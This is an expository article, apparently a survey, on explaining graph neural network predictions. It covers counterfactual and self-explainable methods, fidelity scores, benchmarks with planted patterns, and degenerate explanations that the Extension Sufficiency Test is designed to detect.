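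The number of ties can grow quickly. A suspicious review with five suspicious neighbours and eight honest ones has an average of 6/14, or 0.43. Deleting the edges to any four of the honest neighbours raises the average to exactly 0.6 and changes the classification, and no smaller set of edge deletions does. There are 70 ways to choose those four neighbours, so 70 explanations are tied.

The choice matters even more to someone who wants to contest a decision or get a different one next time, because they can make some changes but not others. For this reason, Lucic and colleagues advise treating counterfactuals as candidates. An organisation could also pick the least embarrassing of several true explanations. Listing all the tied explanations would be more informative, as would stating what they have in common if there are many (here, that t would count as fraudulent with one fewer honest neighbour).

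Explanation subgraphs can have the same problem. In a mutagenic molecule with both a nitro and an amino group, either may be enough for the prediction, so an explainer that searches for the smallest sufficient subgraph may show only one.

### Counterfactuals that add edges

Adding a link can also change the classification. If we link t to one more suspicious review, the average becomes (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.6, which changes the classification to fraudulent. CF-GNNExplainer can't find this counterfactual because it only deletes links. For a review with no links, it has nothing to delete and can't offer any explanation.

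*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) illustrates the benefit of adding edges with a network of drug interactions in which a GNN predicts that drugs A and B are safe together. Only a counterfactual that adds an edge could reveal that the model would predict a risk if A also interacted with a third drug, C. Such networks are incomplete, so A and C may interact even if no one has recorded it. A doctor whose patient already takes C would therefore have a reason to check whether they do.

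Adding edges is difficult because there are so many possible additions. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges has 275 pairs of nodes without an edge. There are 326 ways to delete up to two edges, counting the option of deleting none. Allowing up to two additions as well raises the number of combinations to about 12 million. Several explainers therefore use generative models to propose changes. D4Explainer uses a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic graphs by removing noise. RSGG-CE trains one network to produce counterfactuals and another to tell them apart from real graphs. ATEX-CF uses ideas from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that fool a model.

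Until recently, researchers had mostly compared these methods with explainers that only delete edges. Villia and colleagues compared several of them with one another and found trade-offs between the size of the explanations, their quality and the share of inputs for which a method finds one. GIST, for example, which borrows from image style transfer, does well with two classes but makes large changes and can't control which label results when there are more than two. Added edges can also be unrealistic, such as a bond that gives a carbon atom five partners. The counterfactual would still be true of the model, but a chemist couldn't make the molecule.

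### Self-explainable GNNs and GSAT

Self-explainable GNNs build the selection into the prediction:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor e selects a subgraph, and the classifier g predicts the label from it. Training adjusts both at once, so g learns to predict from the partial graphs that e produces. A post-hoc explainer instead feeds partial graphs to a model trained on complete ones.

GSAT, short for Graph Stochastic Attention, is the method that Miao and colleagues proposed as an alternative to post-hoc explainers. Its extractor first runs a GNN over the graph, then uses a small network to turn the states of each pair of linked nodes u and v into a probability $p_{uv}$ of keeping their edge. It randomly keeps or drops each edge accordingly. The classifier runs the same GNN on what remains and predicts the label. A mathematical device called the Gumbel-softmax trick makes the random step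 differentiable, so the prediction error can train the extractor and the classifier together. The loss is

$$-\log P(Y \mid G_S) + \beta\sum_{(u,v)} D(p_{uv}, r)$$

where $G_S$ is the sampled graph and β sets the strength of the penalty D. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each edge's probability is from a preset value r. Miao and colleagues usually set r to 0.7. An edge that the model keeps 70 per cent of the time then costs nothing, while one that it always keeps costs −β log 0.7, or about 0.36β. The model pays this price only for edges that reduce the prediction error enough to be worth it. These edges, with probabilities close to 1, form the explanation. Unlike GNNExplainer, GSAT has no preference for small or connected explanations. But the classifier also receives a random share of the other edges, so the displayed explanation is not its entire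 input.

On the mutagenicity data, GSAT's ranking of edges scored 99.6 for agreement with the known nitro and amino groups, compared with about 62 for GNNExplainer and 61 for PGExplainer. GSAT was about as accurate as an ordinary GIN on most datasets and more accurate on artificial data with a built-in shortcut, where accuracy rose from 40 to 53 per cent at the weakest shortcut setting. However, agreement with known chemistry measures only plausibility. GSAT also trains a different model from the one the post-hoc methods explain, so its score may be higher partly because its model relies on better evidence.

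Miao and colleagues also prove that if one subgraph determines the label, selecting exactly that subgraph is an optimal solution to the problem that GSAT approximates. The proof assumes that the label also determines the subgraph, apart from random noise. The Mutagenicity dataset doesn't satisfy this assumption, because a nitro group and an amino group can lead to the same label. Huang and colleagues show that for many tasks, the same kind of objective also has a trivial solution, in which a few otherwise meaningless edges encode the label.

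*Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2021) builds explanations into a GNN by using similar examples instead of selecting a subgraph. Its model, SE-GNN, predicts a node's label from the most similar nodes with known labels. It measures similarity by comparing the nodes themselves and matching the edges around them. A fraud analyst would see several earlier reviews that resemble t and the matching parts of their neighbourhoods. These examples may be easier to use than a set of edges, but the similarity scores still come from learned node states that the analyst can't inspect.

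### Global explanations

A typical graph, or prototype, can explain a whole class. XGNN generates one by adding edges one at a time, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to make the GNN as confident as possible in the chosen class. Luo and colleagues note that the result may not occur in any real input. GNNExplainer can instead build a prototype from real cases by aligning the explanations for several nodes of a class and keeping what they share, although aligning graphs is computationally hard. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) extends the idea to counterfactuals, aiming to find changes that apply to a large share of the inputs. A global explanation can also be a logical rule, such as "mutagenic if the molecule contains a nitro group or an amino group". This rule shows that either group is enough, which a single prototype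 can't. But someone has to supply or discover the concepts in the rule and check how often the GNN follows it.

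## How is an explanation tested against the model it describes?

Different explainers can highlight different edges for the same prediction, and the highlighted edges may look convincing whether or not the model used them. Researchers mainly check explanations in one of two ways: they change the graph in line with the explanation and see how the model's output changes, or they build artificial data where they already know what the explanation should be.

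### Fidelity scores

*Fidelity+* is the change in output when researchers remove the explanation from the graph, and *Fidelity−* is the change when they keep only the explanation. For each graph $G_i$ with explanation $S_i$, let $f_{\hat y_i}$ be the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted. Averaged over N graphs, the scores are

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_{\hat y_i}(G_i) - f_{\hat y_i}(G_i \setminus S_i)\big] \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_{\hat y_i}(G_i) - f_{\hat y_i}(S_i)\big]$$

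Fidelity+ estimates whether the explanation was necessary for the prediction, so a high value is good. Fidelity− estimates whether it was sufficient, so a low value is good. Some papers report the share of predictions that change, rather than the change in probability.

We can compute both scores for review t, which has one suspicious neighbour (a) and two honest ones (b and c). With the probability rule from the GNNExplainer example, the model gives "benign" a probability of 0.73.

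| Edges in the explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| t–a | −0.20 | 0.71 |
| t–b | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| t–b and t–c | 0.71 | −0.20 |
| all three | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The edge to a fails on both scores, as it should. The edges to b and c do best, and their Fidelity− is negative because the model would be even more confident without a. Marking the whole neighbourhood does almost as well, although it includes the edge to a, which pushed the other way. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, points out that the full input is always a faithful explanation. Many researchers therefore also report how small an explanation is. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) leaves size out of its framework because rewarding small explanations can favour ones that omit critical features.

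Small differences in definition can change which explanation scores best. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute change in probability. On that definition, the explanation with b and c has a Fidelity− of 0.20, which is worse than the 0.00 for the whole neighbourhood.

Papers also describe Fidelity+ differently, so anyone comparing their results has to check the formulas. Most associate it with necessity, but Proszewska and Siddharth call it sufficiency, and *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes it as measuring how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction.

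Researchers often merge the two scores into one number. The characterization score from *GraphFramEx* (2022) is a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, so an explanation has to do well on both. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) subtracts Fidelity− from Fidelity+ and averages the result over explanations of different sizes. Averaging over sizes matters because most explainers give every edge a weight but don't set a cut-off for which edges belong in the explanation. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) averages over 99 cut-offs.

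### Planted patterns

Unlike fidelity scores, tests on planted patterns, or motifs, compare an explanation with a known correct answer. BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues introduced with GNNExplainer, consists of a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. The model must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside one. Researchers then check whether the explainer scores the house higher than its surroundings. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen part of the house scores higher than a randomly chosen part of its surroundings.

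*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) objects that the model may not use the planted pattern. If it doesn't, a faithful explainer scores badly, while one that outlines the pattern gets a good score it doesn't deserve. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the GraphXAI benchmark collection, raises the same concern about weak models, which may predict from entirely different evidence. It adds that in some existing benchmarks, picking a random node or edge is enough to recover the expected answer.

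There is good evidence that models can predict correctly from only part of the planted pattern. A house is a square with a triangle on top, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that either shape alone led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. The paper proposes searching for the most compact pattern that works for each model and using that as the correct answer, which takes extra computation. Longa and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a dataset where the planted pattern is a three-by-three grid of nodes. The random part of those graphs contains no squares, so a model needs to find only one square of the grid.

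Sometimes a model can't predict the right class from the planted pattern alone. Longa and colleagues trained models to classify graphs as containing one, two, or at least three star shapes. They then gave the trained models the stars without the random graph around them. Every model put all of these inputs in the class for at least three stars, including those with only one. An explainer that marked exactly the right stars would therefore get poor fidelity scores for the other two classes.

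Better benchmarks make it harder to succeed for the wrong reason. In the infection benchmark by Faber and colleagues, 50 of 1,000 nodes are infected, and the model has to predict how far each node is from the nearest infection along directed links. If a node is two steps away, the evidence is a two-link path from an infected node. If no infection can reach a node, the evidence is the absence of any path from an infected node, so the correct explanation covers every route by which an infection could have arrived.

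Agarwal and colleagues used GraphXAI to test eight explainers on artificial and real graphs. The explainers failed when the correct explanation was large. They also failed to preserve the models' fairness properties, which matters to an auditor using explanations to check for discrimination.

The two kinds of test often agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared necessity and sufficiency scores with how well explanations matched the expected patterns on three datasets, including BA-Shapes, and found strong positive correlations. This supports using the scores on data without known answers, at least for choosing between explainers. It is weaker support for trusting the score of a single explanation, because a ranking can be right on average but wrong in individual cases.

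### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

Longa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind, with 12 explainers, eight architectures and six artificial datasets. They measured fidelity and plausibility, which here means agreement with the planted pattern. No explainer was best in every case. On average across architectures, SubgraphX did best on graph classification and GNNExplainer did best on node classification. Methods that score edges did better on graph classification, while methods that score nodes did better on node classification.

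The architecture also mattered, even though most explainers are meant to work with any GNN. For whole graphs, GCN was the easiest to explain and GIN the hardest. Longa and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCNs. But for node classification, explanations of GIN had the highest fidelity, so how explainable an architecture is depends on the task.

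An explanation can have high plausibility but low fidelity. In one dataset, a graph belonged to the positive class if it contained both a grid and a house, and to the negative class if it contained only one of them. For positive graphs, explanations with high plausibility also had high fidelity. But for negative graphs, explanations that marked only the house or grid had low fidelity, while those with high fidelity also marked parts of the random background.

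Longa and colleagues attribute this to "laziness", meaning that the models had learned to recognise the positive class and output "negative" when they didn't find it. A negative prediction then rests on something missing from the graph, which a highlighted subgraph cannot show. The same could happen in fraud detection, where a model may output "benign" simply because it finds no sign of fraud.

The comparison used only training graphs that the models classified correctly, and it ranked each explainer on the class it handled best. The results therefore don't cover explanations of wrong predictions, which developers need to find faults. Two of the eight architectures, GAT and GraphSAGE, also failed to learn three of the four whole-graph tasks well enough to be included.

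### Graphs unlike the training data

Both fidelity scores require running the model on a graph with parts missing. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that removing atoms or bonds from a molecule can leave an out-of-distribution graph, one that is chemically impossible and that the model never encountered in training. If the predicted probability of toxicity then drops, the score is the same whether the model lost evidence it relied on or responded erratically to a broken molecule.

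Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that measured sufficiency or necessity, and by their count 14 did not account for out-of-distribution graphs.

The problem affects how explainers find explanations as well as how researchers score them, because methods such as GNNExplainer also run the model on partly masked graphs. Zhao and colleagues ran GNNExplainer twice on a film review that a GNN had classified as positive, with words as nodes and grammatical relations as edges. The review said that the film wouldn't win any Academy Awards but would win some hearts. One run picked out the phrase about winning hearts, while the other picked out "win academy awards", which the review had denied. Both fragments preserved the positive prediction, but the second is at best a doubtful account of how the model handled the full sentence.

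Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, found that a model's internal representations shifted even when graphs were masked using the known correct explanations. They attribute much of the shift to the masking itself. Multiplying a message by a number below 1 removes information but also shortens the message, and the shorter length may itself affect the network's output. If a mask halves the messages on edges that carry half of the total squared length, the total falls to 62.5 per cent of its original value, and the gap grows with each layer. Their alternative replaces the masked portion of a message with random noise, which keeps the message's expected squared length the same. The result then varies with the noise, so the method has to account for many random draws.

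In *GInX-Eval* (2023), Amara, El-Assady and Ying propose removing the edges that an explainer ranks highest from the graphs and retraining the model on what remains. If accuracy falls, the removed edges contained information that the rest of the graph could not replace. Retraining answers the objection about broken molecules, because the model has now been trained on graphs with edges missing. Amara and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 explainers on six datasets and compared the results with those for random scores, the known correct explanations and the exact reverse of the correct explanations.

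Retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing 12 explainers on six datasets at nine levels of removal would take 648 training runs. A more basic problem is that the retrained model is a different model. Suppose the original relied only on nitro groups to predict mutagenicity, and many mutagenic molecules also contain amino groups. After the nitro groups are removed, the new model can learn to use the amino groups and stay accurate. The nitro groups would then seem unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Retraining is better for finding out which parts of the data are informative than for finding out what a particular model used.

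Robust Fidelity, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the model unchanged. It repeatedly deletes a random part of the explanation, rather than all of it at once, and averages the results. For the sufficiency score, it does the same to the edges outside the explanation. Each altered graph stays closer to the original, but the method requires many more runs of the model, and the user must also choose what share of edges to delete. If that share is too high, the graphs become unfamiliar to the model again, and if it is too low, the score may miss edges that matter only in combination.

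F-Fidelity, a later method by the same group, combines random deletion with fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that adapts the model to graphs with missing parts. This takes far less computation than retraining for every explainer. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the explanation is again scored on a slightly different model from the one it describes.

### Why the scores are not interchangeable

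Azzolin and colleagues show that all these scores combine a set of permitted changes to the graph with a measure of how far the output moves. Fidelity− deletes everything outside the explanation, Robust Fidelity deletes a random part of that material, and other scores set features to zero. They prove that, for some models and graphs, an explanation can get the best possible score under one set of changes and the worst possible under another.

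They also tested this in practice by scoring three models that produce their own explanations. When they replaced the rest of a graph with parts of other graphs and removed random edges, a model called LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT scored 78. When they only removed random edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weak evidence, but it shows that a small change in the test can change a ranking in a paper's results table.

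A more serious problem is that Fidelity+ does not penalize padding. Suppose a one-layer model classifies t, and an explanation includes an edge between two reviews that are several steps away. The model receives no information from that edge, so removing it along with the relevant edges has no additional effect on the prediction, and Fidelity+ is the same whether or not the explanation includes it. Robust Fidelity does not penalize padding either, because each relevant edge has the same chance of deletion however many irrelevant ones the explanation contains.

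Azzolin and colleagues solve this by deleting a fixed number of edges, based on the average size of graphs in the dataset. Adding irrelevant edges to an explanation then lowers its score, because the deletions are less likely to hit the relevant ones. They compared GSAT explanations containing the top 30 per cent of edges with ones containing the top 90 per cent. The necessity score from Robust Fidelity rose only from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

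Azzolin and colleagues prove that perfectly faithful explanations are useless for injective GNNs, which always give different neighbourhoods different internal states. This property makes GIN good at telling graphs apart, but it also means that every edge in a node's k-hop neighbourhood affects the output at least slightly. The only perfectly faithful explanation of the node's prediction is therefore the entire neighbourhood, whatever the model has learned. A useful explanation has to leave out edges with small effects, so someone has to choose the threshold below which an effect is ignored.

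Self-explainable GNNs can avoid this result in principle, because their classifier is supposed to use only the selected subgraph. In practice, information from the rest of the graph still reaches it. For example, many of these models give unselected edges a low weight rather than zero, and pool the states of all nodes at the end. Pooling only the selected nodes improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Setting the weights of unselected edges to zero worked less well. On one artificial dataset, it cut GSAT's accuracy from 92 to 53 per cent, apparently because training with zero weights is difficult.

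The choice of score also matters outside research. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could choose the settings that make its explanations look faithful without disclosing them. An auditor who receives a fidelity score therefore needs to know which changes to the graph produced it.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Removing an edge can mean taking it out of the graph or only setting its message to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues call these structural deletion and message suppression, and they give different averages for review t:

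| Edges removed | Average after deletion | Average after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| t–a | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| t–b | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| t–b and t–c | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Fidelity+ for t–b is therefore 0.39 under deletion. Under suppression it is 0, so the two reviews that hid the fraud have no measured effect.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two procedures give identical results if a model meets two conditions. Adding a zero message must not change the aggregate, and the coefficients must not depend on which other edges are present. GIN meets both. Averaging fails the first, because zero messages still count in the divisor. GCN and GATv2, a revised version of GAT, fail the second, because removing one edge changes the coefficients of the remaining edges.

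To measure how much this matters in trained models, Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank edges in two ways. The first gradually introduces each edge before the network computes its coefficients, which corresponds to deletion. The second gradually introduces only the message, which corresponds to suppression. They then removed the top 10 to 50 per cent of edges in each ranking, once by deletion and once by suppression, and measured how much the output changed. The tests covered nine datasets, with 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and architecture and up to 50 test graphs per model.

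All nine combinations with GIN gave the same result under both procedures, apart from rounding errors, as the proof implies. For GCN and GATv2, 11 combinations had models good enough to report. In 10 of these, the relative fidelity of the two rankings depended on the evaluation procedure. In nine of the 10, each ranking did better under the procedure that had produced it. In the other, the ranking based on suppression did better under both procedures, but by much more under suppression. The remaining combination, a GCN on a dataset with two planted patterns, showed no clear overall effect.

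A comparison between explainers may therefore partly measure whether an explainer and its evaluator define removal in the same way. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, masks messages, so a researcher who evaluates it by deleting edges is using a different procedure from the one it was optimised for. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored this version's rankings by both procedures, the scores differed in seven of the 11 combinations.

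The evidence for GNNExplainer is less clear than for integrated gradients. The researchers also built a version that masks the edges themselves, and each of the two versions did better under its own procedure in only four combinations. Part of the reason may be that GNNExplainer often ranked edges quite differently when rerun on the same graph, and even 1,600 optimisation steps didn't reliably stabilise the ranking.

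Other evaluation choices can also change the result. On the two-pattern dataset, the researchers find no clear effect when they measure the model's raw output score, but a clear one when they measure the probability. They also find a clear effect in the raw score if they treat the two directions of an edge as one unit instead of removing them separately. Published rankings of explainers therefore look fragile. Yuan and colleagues found much higher fidelity for SubgraphX than for GNNExplainer. Di Mauro and colleagues deleted equal numbers of edges for each method and found that removing GNNExplainer's choices changed the predicted class more often in seven of nine combinations. They don't treat this as a general ranking, since the two methods look for different kinds of explanation.

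The right procedure depends on the question. An analyst who asks whether t would have been caught if its author had never linked it to b needs deletion, because the link itself would be absent. A developer who wants to know what information passed along that link needs suppression. Both can test the model under conditions unlike those in training, since deletion can produce impossible molecules and suppression can produce internal states that never occurred in training. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that researchers state which procedure, output measure and unit of removal they used, and try both procedures when the question doesn't settle the choice.

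## When does an explanation misrepresent the model?

Fidelity scores vary with how researchers remove parts of a graph, but some explanations are wrong by any reasonable standard. Self-explainable GNNs were meant to avoid such explanations, but in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme failure they call degenerate explanations, where a model can be right every time while the subgraph it displays has nothing to do with how it reached its predictions.

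### The green and violet nodes

Azzolin and colleagues use artificial graphs to illustrate the problem. Each contains up to 100 red and blue nodes, linked at random, plus one green and one violet node with no links. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. The green and violet nodes carry no information about the label, because every graph has exactly one of each.

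Now suppose that the extractor, the part of the model that selects the explanation, counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise. The classifier receives only the selected node and outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. For a graph with seven red and nine blue nodes, the extractor selects the violet node and the classifier correctly outputs "positive".

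This model classifies every graph correctly. Positive and negative graphs both contain a violet node, but a user who sees one highlighted may conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive. A second model could use green nodes for positive graphs and violet nodes for negative ones and make the same predictions with the opposite explanations.

Accuracy stays perfect because the extractor is itself a GNN that receives the whole graph. It does all the counting, and the selected node only passes the result to the classifier. The classifier uses nothing but the explanation, as designed, but the extractor's selection already determines the prediction, and the user doesn't see why it selected that node.

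The same could happen with review t, whose two honest neighbours, b and c, made it look benign. Suppose the site links every review to its home page and its terms of use. A self-explainable model could average the suspicion scores, then highlight the home page when it predicts "benign" and the terms of use when it predicts "fraudulent". An analyst would see the home page highlighted for t and learn nothing about b and c.

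### Why training permits it

Azzolin and colleagues prove that degenerate explanations can be optimal for GSAT and four other self-explainable models. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The graph fully determines its correct label.
- Each class has its own node that appears in every graph, as green and violet do.
- The extractor treats each node as either fully relevant or irrelevant, and selects at least one.

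Under these assumptions, there is an extractor and a classifier that achieve the lowest possible expected loss while displaying only those uninformative nodes.

This follows from the loss, which in most of these models consists of the prediction error and a penalty that grows with the size of the explanation. The penalty is meant to keep explanations readable. Here the prediction error is zero because the model is always right, and the penalty is as low as it can be because the explanation has only one node. With GSAT's usual settings, displaying the violet node adds about 0.36β to the loss, where β is the strength of the penalty. An accurate explanation would display all 16 red and blue nodes, which the model actually counted, and would add 5.7β.

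Few real datasets have, for each class, a special node that appears in every graph, but similar material is common, such as background pixels in images, punctuation in sentences, and carbon and hydrogen atoms in molecules. A second theorem covers larger patterns that need not appear in every graph, as long as each graph contains at least one pattern reserved for its class. If these patterns are no larger than the correct explanation, a model that displays them can achieve a loss at least as low as one that displays the correct explanation.

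Both theorems show that such solutions exist, but training may not find them. Many other solutions may be just as good, and which one a model learns depends partly on chance.

### What a self-explainable GNN is optimised to show

Even a model without such a code may reveal less than users expect. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that GSAT and several similar models are optimised to produce what they call *trivial explanations*. A trivial explanation is the smallest part of a graph that would receive the same label on its own. The proof assumes perfect accuracy, all-or-nothing scores and a classifier that gives the correct label for any graph it receives.

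Trivial explanations work well when a label depends on the presence of a pattern. Suppose a molecule counts as mutagenic if it contains a nitro group. The nitro group is then the smallest part with that label, and the label stays the same whichever other atoms we put back. A part that guarantees the label in this way is a *prime implicant* if no smaller piece of it also does so. The paper proves that trivial explanations are always prime implicants for positive predictions of this kind, which supports using self-explainable GNNs for such tasks.

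Any single atom is a trivial explanation for the negative label, "not mutagenic", because one atom can't contain a nitro group. By this definition the explanation is ideal, but it would be absurd to tell a chemist that a molecule is safe because of one particular carbon atom.

Two different models can also have the same trivial explanations. Suppose one model outputs "positive" if a graph has at least one edge, and another if every node has an edge. Both output "positive" for a triangle, and any single edge is a trivial explanation for either. Yet the models give different outputs for a graph with two linked nodes and one isolated node. Prime implicants distinguish the models, because a single edge is enough for the first, while the second needs two edges to cover all three nodes. However, finding prime implicants generally takes exponential time, and they can be too large to be useful.

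The triangle also shows why a correct explanation can get a poor faithfulness score. For the first model, the single edge is sufficient but not necessary, because either of the other edges would also be enough. A score that requires both properties is therefore zero, even though this edge is enough for the prediction.

As a partial remedy, Azzolin and colleagues combine a self-explainable GNN with a second channel that learns simple rules about node features. This channel could represent a rule like "more blue than red" directly, without selecting any nodes. On three artificial and five real datasets, the combination performed as well as or better than standard self-explainable GNNs.

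Without the assumption about the classifier, an explanation need not contain any evidence for the label. In the example, a violet node on its own has no blue majority, so its correct label is negative. But the classifier has learned to label it positive, because during training it receives only what the extractor selects.

### Which tests detect a degenerate explanation?

We can apply the usual tests to the colour-counting model. Removing the explanation tests necessity, and the other rows test sufficiency.

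| Test | Green node, in a graph with more red | Violet node, in a graph with more blue |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fidelity−) | Passes, still negative | Fails, becomes negative |
| Remove edges outside the explanation (Robust Fidelity−) | Passes | Passes |
| Remove the explanation (Fidelity+) | Passes, output becomes uncertain | Passes, output becomes uncertain |
| Remove any mix of other nodes and edges | Fails | Fails |

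Green passes the first test by chance, because an empty count is a tie and the model treats ties as negative. Removing edges has no effect because the model only counts nodes. Necessity tests don't help either, since the classifier depends completely on the green and violet nodes. An explanation can therefore pass both Fidelity+ and Fidelity− and still be worthless.

The last row of the table is the basis of the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues propose. For a graph G with explanation R, it is

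$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R\,\subseteq\, G'\,\subseteq\, G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

where f is the whole model, extractor included, and d measures the distance between two outputs. G′ is any graph that contains the explanation and some, all or none of the rest. EST reports the largest change that any of these graphs causes, so a high value is bad. Most earlier scores average over the altered graphs, which can hide a rare but revealing change among many harmless ones.

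There are too many possible graphs G′ to try them all, so EST samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for the remaining edges.

Researchers had usually validated faithfulness scores by checking whether the scores agreed with annotated explanations or were worse for randomised ones. Azzolin and colleagues instead tested how often the scores reject explanations known to be unfaithful. They showed that someone who controls a model's training can deliberately produce misleading explanations, and they used such explanations as test cases. They counted an explanation as rejected by a sufficiency score if any of up to 50 altered graphs changed the prediction or made it highly uncertain.

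Several scores rejected almost none of these explanations. On the coloured graphs, this was true of Robust Fidelity− and of a score that replaces an explanation's surroundings with those from another graph. It was also true of Fidelity− on sentences and Fidelity+ on molecules. Wherever an earlier score had a rejection rate near zero, EST rejected at least about 50 per cent of the explanations. With a larger sample, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on the coloured graphs rose to about 65 per cent, while the other scores either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17 per cent.

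A test that rejected every explanation would also do well on this benchmark. The researchers therefore ran the tests on explanations that contained all the relevant information, such as every blue node in a positive graph. EST rejected at most 7 per cent of these. The score based on swapping surroundings rejected between 35 and 93 per cent, so its better results elsewhere come partly from rejecting too many explanations.

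### The limits of EST

EST still missed up to half of the known failures, probably in part because it samples at random. In the graph with seven red and nine blue nodes, a random draw has a 40 per cent chance of removing the blue majority, so 50 draws will almost certainly lead EST to reject the violet node as an explanation. With 20 red and 80 blue nodes, the chance is less than one in a billion per draw. EST would then pass the same model's explanation, even though an exhaustive search would reject it.

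EST can also flag faithful explanations, because some of the graphs it tries are out-of-distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than missing a misleading explanation. That seems reasonable for an auditor, who can investigate further. It is less suitable for a developer comparing two explainers, because the better one may get more false alarms.

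Finally, passing EST suggests that an explanation leaves out nothing important, but EST doesn't detect redundancy, so an explanation padded with irrelevant nodes will also pass.

### Degenerate explanations without any deception

Azzolin and colleagues also trained models with their standard objectives, using settings that encourage small explanations, to see whether degenerate explanations arise by themselves. The datasets were the coloured graphs, images of handwritten digits converted into graphs, the Mutagenicity molecules, and sentences with a positive or negative tone.

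| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | One red or one blue node |
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background pixels |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Individual atoms |
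| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Individual atoms |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The whole sentence |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

SMGNN, which directly penalises the size of its explanations, shows the widest range of results. Its explanations were almost useless for digits but apparently good for sentences, and a user could not have predicted this difference from accuracy alone. GSAT's perfect result on sentences is less impressive than it looks, because an explanation that includes the whole sentence can't fail EST.

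GSAT's explanations for the coloured graphs are a milder failure. An explanation consisting of one blue node identifies the right colour but does not show that the model had to count all the blue nodes. In one training run, EST rejected 59 per cent of these explanations, Fidelity− rejected 1 per cent and Robust Fidelity− rejected none.

The researchers made SMGNN's size penalty a hundred times as strong as in their standard setup but kept GSAT's usual settings, so the gap between 99.5 and 2.4 per cent on digits doesn't show that SMGNN is inherently that much worse than GSAT. The result does suggest a risk for developers who ask for very small explanations, because they may get meaningless ones while accuracy falls by only about three percentage points. EST wasn't essential for detecting this case, since Robust Fidelity− rejected 95.5 per cent of the same explanations.

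The result for molecules is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Miao and colleagues found that GSAT's explanations almost perfectly matched the known nitro and amino groups in mutagenicity data. But Azzolin and colleagues scored atoms instead of bonds and used a different GNN inside GSAT. A good result for one configuration of an architecture may therefore not carry over to another, and someone who relies on its explanations would have to test their own model.

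Known safeguards against degenerate explanations seem only partly effective. One, developed for text models, trains a second predictor on everything outside the explanation and penalises the extractor if that predictor succeeds. DIR, a self-explainable GNN, has a similar safeguard, but it still highlighted the violet node for negative graphs in one run when the researchers restricted its explanations to 1 per cent of the nodes. Another is to use the same network for the extractor and the classifier. GSAT does this, but EST still rejected most of GSAT's explanations for molecules and coloured graphs.

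### Explanations that change with the random seed

An explanation can also mislead because the same procedure might have produced many others. Earlier studies reviewed by Azzolin and colleagues found that small changes to a graph can drastically alter its explanation while the prediction stays the same. Choices unrelated to the graph can change the explanation too, such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights.

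Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, studied this with GNNExplainer. Their models had to distinguish two kinds of artificial graphs of 300 nodes. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, links are placed between nodes at random, so most nodes have a similar number of links. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones, which produces a few large hubs. Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked) and its core number. The core number is the largest k for which the node belongs to a group whose members all have at least k links within the group.

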